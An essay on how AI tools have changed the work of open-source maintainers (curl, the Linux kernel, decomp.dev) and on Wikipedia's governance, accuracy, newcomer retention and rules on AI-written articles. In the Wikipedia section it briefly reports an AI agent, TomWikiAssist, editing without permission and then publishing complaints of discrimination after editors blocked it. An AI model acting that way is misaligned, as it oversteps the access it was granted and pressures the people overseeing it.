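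In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg reported that the share of reports identifying a real flaw had fallen from more than 15 percent in earlier years to under 5 percent in 2025. Obvious AI slop explains only part of the drop, since excluding it would have raised the share to just 6 percent or so. Stenberg also blamed worse reports from humans, and people who seemed more interested in finding fault with curl than in helping it. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit careless ones.

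AI was already producing useful reports by then. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI analysis tools, and it led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026 Stenberg said that slop had largely given way to a flood of reports, many of them very good, which took up hours of his day. Better AI had made the reports more accurate but had not reduced the work, because someone has to confirm a real flaw and then fix it.

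### Studies of AI and open-source productivity

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift of work in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They followed open-source projects after the release of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Output rose, mainly because of less experienced contributors, but the new code needed more rework. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own.

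*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. Adopters wrote much more code at first, but the gain faded within a few months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 percent and the code's complexity by about 41 percent, and both increases lasted. Projects choose whether to adopt a tool, so neither study is as strong as an experiment.

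In the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research group METR had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

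That result is out of date. When METR repeated the study with newer tools in late 2025, returning developers finished about 18 percent faster with AI, though the uncertainty range included no effect. Many developers also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the study probably underestimated the gain. But METR timed the people doing the tasks, so even a large gain wouldn't show how AI affects maintainers who receive patches from strangers.

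### The kernel from January to September 2026

Kernel developers argued for much of a year about how to treat AI before they wrote rules. In January, Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews memory-management code, pushed for wording aimed at slop. Torvalds replied that documentation would not help because people who send slop don't label it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Stricter requirements might also have kept out useful newcomers. Williams (2026), replying to *Guidelines for tool-generated content*, warned against destroying "that wellspring of new contributors".

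The guidance came out with Linux 7.0 in April. It followed a consensus at the previous year's summit that a human must answer for every patch and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). An AI agent could not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a patch's origin. Contributors who had used AI were to name the tool and model in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

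By then the networking developers had AI reviewing every patch. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.0*, estimated that about 13 percent of the AI's reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting. On balance he thought it caught many real mistakes, especially in error-handling code, which people seldom test. The average number of versions per patch series rose from 1.96 to 2.24, and he took this as a sign that merging code had become harder because the AI found more problems. But the average for single patches fell slightly, from 1.37 to 1.32.

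Contributors complained that the AI flagged different problems each time they sent a new version. Kicinski explained that it could generate endless possible faults and explored them in a somewhat random order. He worried most that AI reviews might discourage human reviewers, whose numbers had dipped slightly that cycle. The dip may have been unrelated to AI, since the networking code also took in 20.9 percent fewer commits than in the previous cycle, partly because of the winter holidays.

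In March the Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches across the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it on 1,000 recent changes that had introduced bugs, and it found 53 percent of the bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. That is an impressive score on known bugs, but it doesn't measure how much time maintainers spend on false alarms.

Security reports to the Linux kernel followed the same course as curl's. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them, said in the spring that they had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. Torvalds worried more about projects that could not add maintainers. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* (2026), he warned in May that floods of AI bug reports could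 burn out small teams and lone maintainers, especially when the senders never answer questions.

The effect then showed up in the kernel's release candidates, its weekly test versions. These normally shrink as a release approaches, because developers are only fixing bugs. In August, a week before Linux 7.2 was due, the seventh candidate still had more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors. Torvalds called this size the "new normal" and attributed much of it to AI review, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). People had written most of the fixes for these bugs, which AI tools had found.

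Torvalds was less sure about the next cycle. He wrote that the size of the second release candidate for Linux 7.3 might be random but that everyone would blame AI anyway. In *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, Constantin (2026) counted 615 commits from 292 contributors in that candidate. The finished 7.3 release had 31 percent more changesets than 6.19, which came out eight months earlier, and nearly two and a half times as many first-time contributors.

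### What the October rule change says

The "Assisted-by" line should have shown how much of this growth came from AI, but few people used it. About 10 percent of changesets in the 7.3 cycle up to its seventh release candidate carried the line (1,884 of 18,533). According to Linux Stans, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors used language models. These figures suggest that many AI-assisted patches went untagged, but they can't show what share did, because his guess was about contributors and the tag count is about patches. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash.

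Maintainers had disagreed about the line since July. Christian Brauner's patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming a model gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". In *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) resisted a proposal to remove the line altogether, as he found it useful for patches in his own areas. Other maintainers in the same discussion wanted to know about AI use so they could decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but they did not need a formal tag for that.

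On 8 October about 30 developers at the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the line, and the next day Sasha Levin posted a patch to do so. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) noted on 16 October that the patch had wide support but had not yet been merged. It changes one rule and leaves the others in place:

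| Rule | Before | Under the October patch |
|---|---|---|
| Add an "Assisted-by" line if AI helped | Required | Dropped |
| Explain which tools produced which parts | Requested | Still requested |
| A person must understand the code, sign off and answer for it | Required | Still required |
| A maintainer may reject tool-generated work outright | Allowed | Still allowed |

These rules cover everyone who sends a patch, including volunteers, company engineers and maintainers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to disclose any meaningful amount of tool-generated content, and even to include short prompts, so some headlines went too far in announcing that people no longer had to declare AI use. The guidelines exempt spelling corrections and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable. The summit suggested putting the information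 in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will therefore see it, but it won't necessarily enter the kernel's permanent record of changes, which will make AI's share even harder for later researchers to count.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that this endangers the GPL. American law does not protect purely AI-generated text, so if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel people wrote, companies could ignore the licence. The argument is weak for the current kernel, because people wrote most of the code before such tools existed and still hold copyright in it. The tag also never identified individual lines. But copyleft depends on copyright, so the concern will grow with the share of machine-written code.

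Torvalds, the kernel's most experienced developer, had meanwhile begun to use AI on it himself, and even he could produce AI-assisted patches faster than his colleagues could verify them. In mid-October he posted ten patches, written with Anthropic's Claude Code, to relieve a slowdown when many processors read the same file. They made one artificial test 23 times faster. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order, and Torvalds passed the work to another developer, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

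### Whether the flood has peaked

On 8 November Torvalds wrote that fixes for BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it, were now outpacing new bug reports. He thought most other areas had not reached that point but that the trend might be starting to reverse, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relayed The Register's account that the worst of the "patchpocalypse" might be over.

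Three days later, news came that Stoakes was stepping down from reviewing the kernel's memory-management patches. He said that slop already made up about half of what he saw, if not more. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (2026) attributes his decision to the volume of submissions and a shortage of reviewers.

Torvalds and Stoakes may both be right. The kernel has a finite number of old bugs, and AI tools that find and help fix them can work through them. New patches from people who want their names in Linux have no similar limit, so bug reports could fall without making Stoakes's old job any easier.

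### Who pays for AI review

An AI reviewer needs computing power for every patch it reads. Kicinski announced in August that he had secured a budget to use Meta's language models, and that several leading models would check each patch to filter out invented problems (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). Google pays for Sashiko. *AI-Assisted Open Source Development* (Mason, Bacik and Gushchin, 2026), a proposal for an October conference session on such tools, lists its authors' employers as Meta, Anthropic and Google.

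AI companies have also made offers to smaller projects. In February 2026 Anthropic offered up to 10,000 open-source developers six months of its most expensive personal subscription. Applicants normally needed a project with 5,000 stars on GitHub or a million monthly downloads, though Anthropic also invited maintainers of important but less visible software to apply. OpenAI then offered six months of its own coding tools. In March Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and GitHub gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and a related security foundation, partly to help maintainers handle AI-generated reports. Kroah-Hartman said that grants alone would not solve the problem.

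A six-month subscription may help a maintainer clear a backlog, but the reports will keep coming after it ends. Free tools also help least when a project lacks a second person who knows the code. Lasse Collin at xz could have used an AI reviewer, but he would still have been responsible for the project when he was ill.

The expense may also limit who can contribute, since an ordinary PC may no longer be enough. Torvalds finishes each session with an AI cleanup that runs for a couple of hours, more than a free account allows. At the October summit, LWN's editor asked whether this would shut out bright newcomers. According to LWN's report, as quoted by LPAR, Torvalds answered that the kernel project wanted only serious developers, and that being serious included having enough resources. He also said it was time to make contributing harder for new people.

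### The vibe-coding model

Vibe coding means telling an AI agent what a program should do and accepting the code without reading much of it. The agent builds the program largely from open-source libraries. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), by the economists Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés and colleagues, models what happens to those libraries:

1. A developer decides whether to spend time creating a library, without knowing how good it will turn out to be.
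2. She then decides whether to share it. Her return comes from users who read the documentation, hire her, buy something or spread her name.
3. Users choose between working with the library directly and letting an agent do so.
4. An agent saves the user effort, but the developer gets less attention and income from that user.

AI also makes libraries easier to write, so its overall effect could be good or bad. In the model, if developers earn returns only through direct contact with users, widespread vibe coding leads to fewer and worse libraries. Since new software builds on old software, the losses spread, and users can end up worse off even though each works faster.

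A simplified version with invented numbers shows the condition for survival. A library has 1,000 users, each worth $10 a year to its developer when they use it directly, and costs $6,000 a year to maintain. If *v* is the share who use it through agents, and each of those brings in a fraction *f* of what a direct user does, it pays for itself when:

$10,000 × (1 − v + f × v) ≥ yearly cost

If people who use the library through AI agents bring in nothing, the library fails once more than 40 percent of users have switched to agents. If AI cuts the cost of maintenance to $4,000, the library can survive until more than 60 percent have switched. If 90 percent switch, it can survive at that lower cost only if each agent user brings in at least a third as much as a direct user.

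Tailwind, a free toolkit for styling web pages, fits the model well. The company behind it advertised its paid designs in the documentation. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent. He had just laid off three-quarters of the company's engineers. Several companies then offered sponsorship. There is also broader evidence that programmers now ask each other fewer questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect.

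The assumption about income holds for fewer projects. Most of the contributors surveyed by Gerosa and colleagues did not take part for pay. Companies pay kernel developers because they need the kernel, and they still need it when AI agents use Linux. Contributors' reputations are more at risk, because a programmer who never learns which libraries her agent chose can't admire the people who wrote them.

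The model also assumes that people who use AI agents don't communicate with maintainers, but the maintainers of curl and the Linux kernel have heard far more from people using AI than they wanted. This may be worse for a maintainer than silence, since she loses readers and customers and has more reports to check. The model best explains the danger to projects like Tailwind, which sell something to the people who read their documentation, but the paper's title overstates the danger to open source as a whole.

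### The closure of decomp.dev

In some volunteer projects, checking code takes almost no effort. Hobbyists who decompile a video game try to recover its source code from the finished program. They write a piece of code, compile it with the tools the original developers used, and compare the result with the game. The piece is done when every byte matches. Rebuilding a single game could take a team years, and the website decomp.dev tracked volunteers' progress on each one.

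TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompilation suits AI agents because a computer can check their results against the original. By October 2026 hobbyists were using agents to rebuild games far faster than before. On 15 October decomp.dev announced it was closing. The site said that AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down…* (2026).

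A shortage of reviewers can't explain this, because checking the code only means testing whether the bytes match. In terms of Benkler's reward equation, the hobbyists lost the pleasure of solving the puzzle and the respect of others who knew how hard it was. They valued these more than the code, and a faster agent can't restore them. People who want the code do get it sooner, so counting only rebuilt games would make this look like a success.

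Whether a project still needs its community once the code is written depends on whether the code has to keep changing. A decompiled game is finished once it matches the original, so the code can outlast the group that made it. The Linux kernel keeps changing, so it needs people who can judge a change to memory management. They have mostly learned to do this by sending in small patches and being told what was wrong with them. If agents write the small patches and maintainers stop teaching newcomers, Linux may keep growing for years before it runs short of people who can replace reviewers like Stoakes. AI may become good enough to review patches too, but companies and volunteers would still have to agree on whose judgement to accept when they want different things from the kernel.

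## Wikipedia's volunteers, quality and self-government

A maintainer must approve a patch to the Linux kernel before users receive it, but most edits to Wikipedia appear immediately and other people check them afterwards. Wikipedia employs none of the people who write or check its articles, so it is a better test than Linux of what volunteers can run on their own. Its editors have also had 25 years to accumulate rules and ranks, so it is also a test of whether a project can stay open as it ages.

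### How editors write and check an article

Suppose a reader notices that the article on her town gives the wrong year for the opening of its bridge. She clicks "edit", corrects the year and cites a local newspaper.

1. The software publishes her version and keeps every earlier one, so anyone can restore the old text with a click or two. Editors call this reverting.
2. A bot, meaning a program that edits by itself, scans the change for obvious vandalism.
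3. Volunteers who patrol recent changes may look at it, as may anyone who has put the article on a personal watchlist.
4. If somebody reverts her, she is supposed to argue her case on the article's talk page instead of simply changing the year back.
5. If the two of them can't agree, they can ask other editors to comment. Someone who wasn't involved then sums up the arguments, and a majority doesn't automatically win.

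Wikipedia's rules require that readers be able to verify what an article says in a published source. A patroller reviewing an edit that adds a year to an article about a bridge therefore doesn't need to know anything about bridges, only whether the cited newspaper gives that year. This keeps the work of integrating edits small.

Administrators are volunteers whom other editors have approved. They can delete and lock pages and block accounts, but they have no special say over what an article contains. On the English edition, an elected Arbitration Committee rules on disputes about conduct that nobody else could settle. It can ban people, but it doesn't decide whose version of an article is right.

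The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, develops the software and raises money. It doesn't write articles or assign them, and editors resist when it seems to overstep. In 2019 it banned an administrator of the English edition for a year without consulting the community. About 20 other administrators resigned in protest, and the Arbitration Committee later lifted the ban. In June 2025 the foundation began testing AI-written summaries at the top of articles but paused the trial within days because so many editors objected.

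In his handbook chapter, Benkler argues that decisions on Wikipedia are seldom final and considers this a strength. One of its central rules is "Ignore all rules", and one administrator may act against another's decision. This openness lets people keep trying things that a manager would have ruled out early, but it also lets them argue about the same sentence for years.

### How accurate Wikipedia is

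In December 2005 the journal *Nature* compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It sent pairs of science entries to experts without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller mistakes, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article compared with three.

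In its March 2006 reply, *Fatally Flawed*, Britannica's publisher complained that *Nature* had given some reviewers extracts instead of whole entries, had taken other texts from Britannica's yearbook, and had counted many correct statements as errors. *Nature* refused to retract the article, partly because the reviewers had judged both encyclopedias blind. Blind reviewing answers a charge of favouritism but not the complaint about extracts, because cutting an entry short makes it look as if its author left things out. Wikipedia was probably further behind Britannica than *Nature*'s figures suggest, though it was less than five years old at the time of the comparison.

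Later studies mostly find that Wikipedia is accurate but incomplete. In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014), Jona Kräenbring and colleagues checked entries on 100 drugs against textbooks and found them 99.7 percent accurate and 84 percent complete. In 2011, the political scientist Adam Brown reviewed thousands of articles on American candidates and elections. He found that they were almost always accurate but that omissions were very common, especially on older or more obscure subjects.

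Bias, too, seems to depend on how much attention an article gets. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but the difference shrank as more people revised them.

This makes the pages that few people read the most vulnerable. In 2005 a prankster wrote that the American journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for about four months. Coverage also follows the interests of the people who edit. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) cites a study which found that women made only 9 percent of edits and that articles of particular interest to women were shorter. About a fifth of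 the biographies on the English edition are of women. The sourcing rule that makes edits easy to check also keeps out people whom journalists and historians have overlooked. In May 2018 a reviewer turned down a draft about the physicist Donna Strickland because its sources didn't show that she was notable enough, and in October she won a Nobel Prize.

### Why good newcomers left

The English edition had 56,400 active editors in March 2007, defined as registered users who made at least five edits that month, but the number then began to fall. One explanation was that the encyclopedia was nearly finished, so there was less to do. Halfaker and colleagues doubted this because editors had rated only 0.36 percent of articles "good". That is weaker evidence than it looks, since an article can get the rating only if somebody nominates it for review.

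They suspected that Wikipedia was driving away people it needed. To test this, they had to separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals, who ought to leave. They drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Experienced Wikipedians and researchers judged each newcomer's first editing session without seeing its date. They sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who meant well but weren't productive, and people who made valuable contributions. They counted a newcomer as having "survived" if she edited again two to six months later.

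The quality of newcomers had not collapsed. The share who at least meant well dropped from 92 to 80 percent between early 2005 and early 2006, a year before the decline in editors began, and then held roughly steady. Their treatment changed much more:

| Well-meaning newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one early edit reverted | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Survived | 25.6% | 11.7% |

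During the years of rapid growth, Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, had urged editors in 2006 to put quality ahead of quantity, and the Seigenthaler affair had made them quicker to delete. They had also built tools to cope with the volume of edits. The first bot to fight vandals appeared in 2006, after a group began inserting the cartoon character Squidward all over the encyclopedia. By 2012 a successor, ClueBot NG, was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools left the decision to a person but made it very fast. Huggle shows a volunteer one suspicious edit after another, with buttons to approve or reject each one.

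An editor working by hand might fix a newcomer's sentence instead of reverting it, or at least explain the revert, but users of the reverting tool Huggle rarely did either. When a newcomer went to the talk page to discuss a revert, as the rules advise, Huggle users replied 7 percent of the time, while editors who had reverted by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010.

Halfaker and colleagues then estimated how reverts related to whether newcomers kept editing, controlling for the year they joined and how much they edited in their first session. Among well-meaning newcomers, being reverted was associated with about 40 percent lower odds of continuing to edit. A revert made with a tool was associated with a further drop of nearly 90 percent in those odds, but that estimate comes from few cases and is compatible with almost no extra effect. The study's evidence is stronger on timing than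 on cause. Its judges didn't agree well enough on who was productive for the analysis to separate clumsy beginners from skilled ones, and beginners who made poor edits may have been more likely both to be reverted and to quit. Retention also fell over the years for reasons that reverts didn't explain.

Newcomers found the rules harder to change as well. Editors proposed 217 new policies and guidelines in 2005 and adopted 27. In 2006 they proposed 348 and adopted 24, and in 2011 they proposed only 16. People increasingly wrote essays instead, which anyone may publish but which are not binding.

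In 2018 Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated what they could of the study on hundreds of other wikis. They found much the same pattern, so it isn't unique to Wikipedia.

Wikipedia has tried to treat newcomers more kindly. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, a page set up to welcome and support them. A later controlled experiment found that newcomers invited there were more likely to keep editing.

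The number of active editors stopped falling in about 2014, at around 30,000, and had recovered to nearly 40,000 by the early 2020s, so the predictions of collapse were wrong. But the English edition passed seven million articles in 2025, about four times as many as in March 2007, and the number of articles per active editor has risen from about 30 to something like 180 since then. Most articles need little attention in any given month, but editors still have to monitor them to find the ones that do.

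### Whether founders become an oligarchy

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even socialist parties committed to democracy end up controlled by a few leaders. According to his "iron law of oligarchy", a small group takes over as an organisation grows, then starts to put its own interests ahead of the members'. Wikis looked like a promising exception because appointing another administrator requires no extra resources.

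Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the law on wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that Wales co-founded to apply Wikipedia's methods to other subjects, such as video games and television series. Of 76,473 wikis, they took the 1 percent with the most contributors and dropped those with faulty records, which left 683. The median wiki had 218 editors and seven administrators. They followed each one week by week until April 2010 and asked three things as its total number of contributors grew:

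- Did it become less likely to appoint a new administrator?
- Did administrators do more of the editing on the pages where members discuss policy and run the site?
- Did administrators revert experienced contributors more often? Shaw and Hill counted as experienced anyone with at least five edits that had stood and no more than a quarter of them reverted, so that vandals would not distort the result.

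The answer was yes each time. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, kept gaining contributors until 2010 but appointed no administrators after late 2005.

The effects are small, however. Shaw and Hill write that a 1 percent rise in the number of accounts goes with a 3 percent rise in administrators' policy edits and a 5 percent rise in their reverts of experienced people. Their own table of coefficients implies much less:

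| When the number of contributors doubles | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Odds of appointing an administrator in a given week | −14% |
| Administrators' edits to policy pages | +2% |
| Administrators' reverts of experienced contributors | +3% |

These figures are adjusted for how active each wiki is. The result for appointments is more substantial than the last two, which amount to a fraction of an edit per week on a typical wiki. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that members might not notice a difference that small.

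The measures can also be read more charitably. Administrators may do more of the work on policy pages because nobody else wants to, as with dull maintenance in free software. When an administrator reverts an experienced contributor, the two clearly disagree, but the administrator may not be protecting a position. Shaw and Hill found that a few wikis in their sample stayed much more democratic than the rest, but they could not explain why.

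Wikipedia itself had a worse case than anything in these averages. From about 2011, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language edition. They blocked people who disagreed with them, and articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist wartime regime. Wikimedia's volunteers did not remove the group's most influential member until 2020. Openness gave little protection, because the administrators could block anyone likely to vote against them.

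The English edition shows some of the same narrowing. Its editors approved 408 new administrators in 2007 and seven in 2021, largely because candidates dreaded a week of public questioning. In late 2024 the editors tried electing administrators by secret ballot and began letting 25 people force an administrator to seek approval again, changes that an entrenched elite would have had little reason to allow.

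Studies of how the English edition makes decisions are more favourable than the Wikia study. The sociologist Piotr Konieczny concluded in 2009 that many features of Wikipedia prevented or slowed the growth of oligarchy. He later studied the edition's best-known collective decision, its one-day blackout in January 2012 in protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill before the US Congress. About 1,800 editors debated whether to protest. In *Wikipedia in the anti-SOPA protests*, Konieczny (2016) treats this as a case of direct, deliberative democracy. The decision was unusual and the issue mattered to nearly every editor, so the case is weaker evidence about who decides routine disputes over article text.

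The evidence suggests that power in these projects tends to concentrate among the people who arrived early. How much harm this does depends on whether outsiders can still challenge them. Thousands of people read the discussions on a large edition, but too few read them on the Croatian edition to provide that check.

### Whether taking part makes people better

Benkler and Nissenbaum (2006) were more hopeful about the same projects. In *Commons-Based Peer Production and Virtue*, they argued that a society with more opportunities for virtuous behaviour is more likely to produce virtuous people, and that people who practise a virtue may adopt it as part of who they are. Correcting a stranger's article for nothing is generous, and on this view that generosity may become a lasting habit. According to a summary on the sociology site The Society Pages, they discuss four groups of virtues and put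 autonomy, or directing one's own life, first.

This philosophical argument is difficult to test because people who are already generous may be more likely to join. In the handbook chapter, Benkler himself says that nobody had yet investigated whether taking part changes people's willingness to cooperate. *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (2009), by Katherine Panciera, Aaron Halfaker and Loren Terveen, suggests a selection effect, since the people who went on to edit the most were already unusually active in their first days. But the study measured effort, not character, so it does not settle the claim about virtue.

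Shaw and Hill's findings are compatible with Benkler and Nissenbaum's claim about generosity, since a person can learn to be helpful on a wiki that the same few administrators have run for years. Benkler and Nissenbaum's claim about autonomy is harder to reconcile with those findings, or with the experience of a newcomer who gets a template warning from a bot and no answer to her question.

### Rules on AI-written articles

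A language model can produce a well-written article that cites sources but is wrong. Wikipedia's system relies on bad edits taking less effort to undo than to make. But someone can generate an article with AI in a few seconds, and a checker then has to look up every source.

The best-known estimate of the amount of AI-generated text on Wikipedia comes from Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). They set detection software to flag only 1 percent of articles written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on new articles from August 2024. It flagged about 5 percent of new articles in English and a smaller share in French, German and Italian. The flagged articles tended to be poorer, and some promoted a business or one side of a political dispute.

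Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university teachers set Wikipedia articles as coursework, wrote in *Announcing the 2026–2027 Annual Plan* (2026) that it had seen "a real risk of hallucinated or unverifiable content" reaching Wikipedia from students' work in its programmes. When it checked earlier student articles that a detector had flagged, it found invented references in only a small share of them. Far more often, the source was real but didn't support the sentence, a problem that patrollers will miss if they only check that the source exists.

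In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed the AI's output. These signs include references to nonexistent books and leftover phrases addressed to the chatbot's user. In March 2026, editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles because the results often broke Wikipedia's core policies. Editors may still use AI to suggest corrections to their own writing and to help with translation, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). The IBTimes UK headline *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) therefore overstates the ban.

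The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May. InternetUA reports that translators must know both languages and check the result carefully, and that editors may also use AI to look for sources. The person who makes an edit is responsible for it.

An AI agent called TomWikiAssist also edited the English edition without permission. After editors blocked it, the agent published posts complaining of discrimination against AI. Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models invented facts less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He thought agents might help by alerting editors to news they would otherwise miss.

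Unlike Wikipedia, the Linux kernel accepts AI-written code if a person takes responsibility for it. The difference makes sense because developers can compile and test a patch, but no program can yet be trusted to confirm that a cited book supports a claim in an article. The main benefit of Wikipedia's ban is that volunteers can remove text they recognise as AI-generated without first disproving it line by line, though the ban can't stop people from using AI secretly.

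That saving carries a risk, because AI detectors and experienced editors both make mistakes. A student who writes stiffly, or in her second language, may have her own work deleted as AI-generated. If that happens often, the new rule will drive off good newcomers, as Huggle did.

Small editions don't have enough people to enforce a ban. Contributors who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of the Greenlandic edition with machine translations, some of them meaningless. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked Wikimedia to close it, and the committee responsible agreed in 2025.

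### Small tasks and cheap servers

Wikipedia's editions together hold more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages. Volunteers could produce something so large because an encyclopedia is unusually easy to divide into small tasks, few of which have to wait for any other. Correcting a year in an article about a bridge takes two minutes, and a mistake there doesn't affect the article on photosynthesis. By contrast, a faulty line in an operating system's kernel can crash the whole machine.

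Volunteers do less well at jobs that can't be split up. Nobody can assign a volunteer to bring 500 neglected biographies up to the same standard, or to make two articles on the same war agree with each other. Benkler points out that Wikipedia has to maintain quality while expanding almost without limit, a problem Britannica's editors didn't have because their pages were limited.

Wikipedia's equipment costs little for a site of its size. The Wikimedia Foundation, which has about 650 staff, spent about $178 million in the year to June 2024, including about $106 million on salaries and benefits and about $3 million on internet hosting. The hosting figure excludes the engineers who maintain the machines and the purchase of new ones, but a charity funded largely by small donations could afford even several times that amount. Contributors supply the rest of the equipment by editing on computers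 they already own.

Cheap servers also help editors govern themselves. In February 2002, when a company still owned Wikipedia, contributors to the Spanish edition feared that it would start selling advertising. Most of them left, copied the openly licensed text to a server at the University of Seville and continued there. Wikipedia has never carried advertisements, probably partly because the Spanish editors left. The text is still easy to copy, but a breakaway group would struggle to take Wikipedia's readers with it.

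## The condition that physical capital be cheap and widely owned

Benkler's theory depends on contributors already owning the equipment they need, as Wikipedia's editors do. In *Coase's Penguin*, he gave four reasons why peer production had emerged when it did: information is nonrival, talent varies widely, communication had become cheap, and so had the equipment for producing information, which for most of the twentieth century had included large printing presses, record-pressing plants and film studios. In a footnote, he restricted his hypothesis about matching people with tasks to conditions in which computers are "cheap and widely available". This let him treat human creativity as the only scarce resource and leave aside who gets to use the machines, a question that can't be avoided with the largest AI models.

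### Steam engines, cars and PCs

Two years later, in *Sharing Nicely*, Benkler distinguished how much equipment an activity needs from how many people own that equipment. An activity is capital-intensive if its equipment costs a lot compared with its labour, but millions of people may each own and control part of that equipment. Benkler thought this spread of ownership was what mattered, because it lets people act without first raising money from investors or taxpayers.

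He called a good "lumpy" if people can buy it only in packages of a certain size. A car is lumpy because nobody can buy a third of one. He also sorted goods by "granularity", a word he had earlier used for the size of tasks. A good's granularity depends on its price, how much of it people want and how rich they are.

| Granularity | Example | Who buys it | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Cup of coffee | One person, in the amount she wants | Nothing |
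| Medium | Car, PC | One person, for her own use | Empty seats, idle processor time |
| Large | Steam engine | A business that combines many people's demand | Little, because the owner can put it to work |

Shareable goods are lumpy, meaning they come in units of fixed capacity, and mid-grained, meaning many individuals can afford one but don't use all of its capacity. In 2004 a PC was a shareable good in the United States, Europe and Japan, but Benkler classed it as large-grained in Bangladesh, where few people could afford one.

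Benkler used an example of 20 people to show where spare computing capacity comes from. Five want 5 units of computing, five want 4, five want 3 and five want 2. A computer supplies 6 units and costs as much as 4 units are worth, so only the ten people who want at least 4 units buy one. They own 60 units and use 45, leaving 15 idle, while the other ten go without the 25 units they want. The owners could sell their spare units or give them away. Benkler argued that giving them away often works better when each person has too little to offer to make a sale worth arranging.

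### SETI@home

The largest example of donated computing time was SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that searched radio signals from space for signs of other civilisations. Volunteers installed a screen saver that ran when their computer was idle. It downloaded a batch of signals, looked for regular patterns and sent back the result. About 4.5 million people took part. In 2003 their computers together performed 54 trillion calculations a second, compared with about 36 trillion for the fastest conventional supercomputer, Japan's Earth Simulator.

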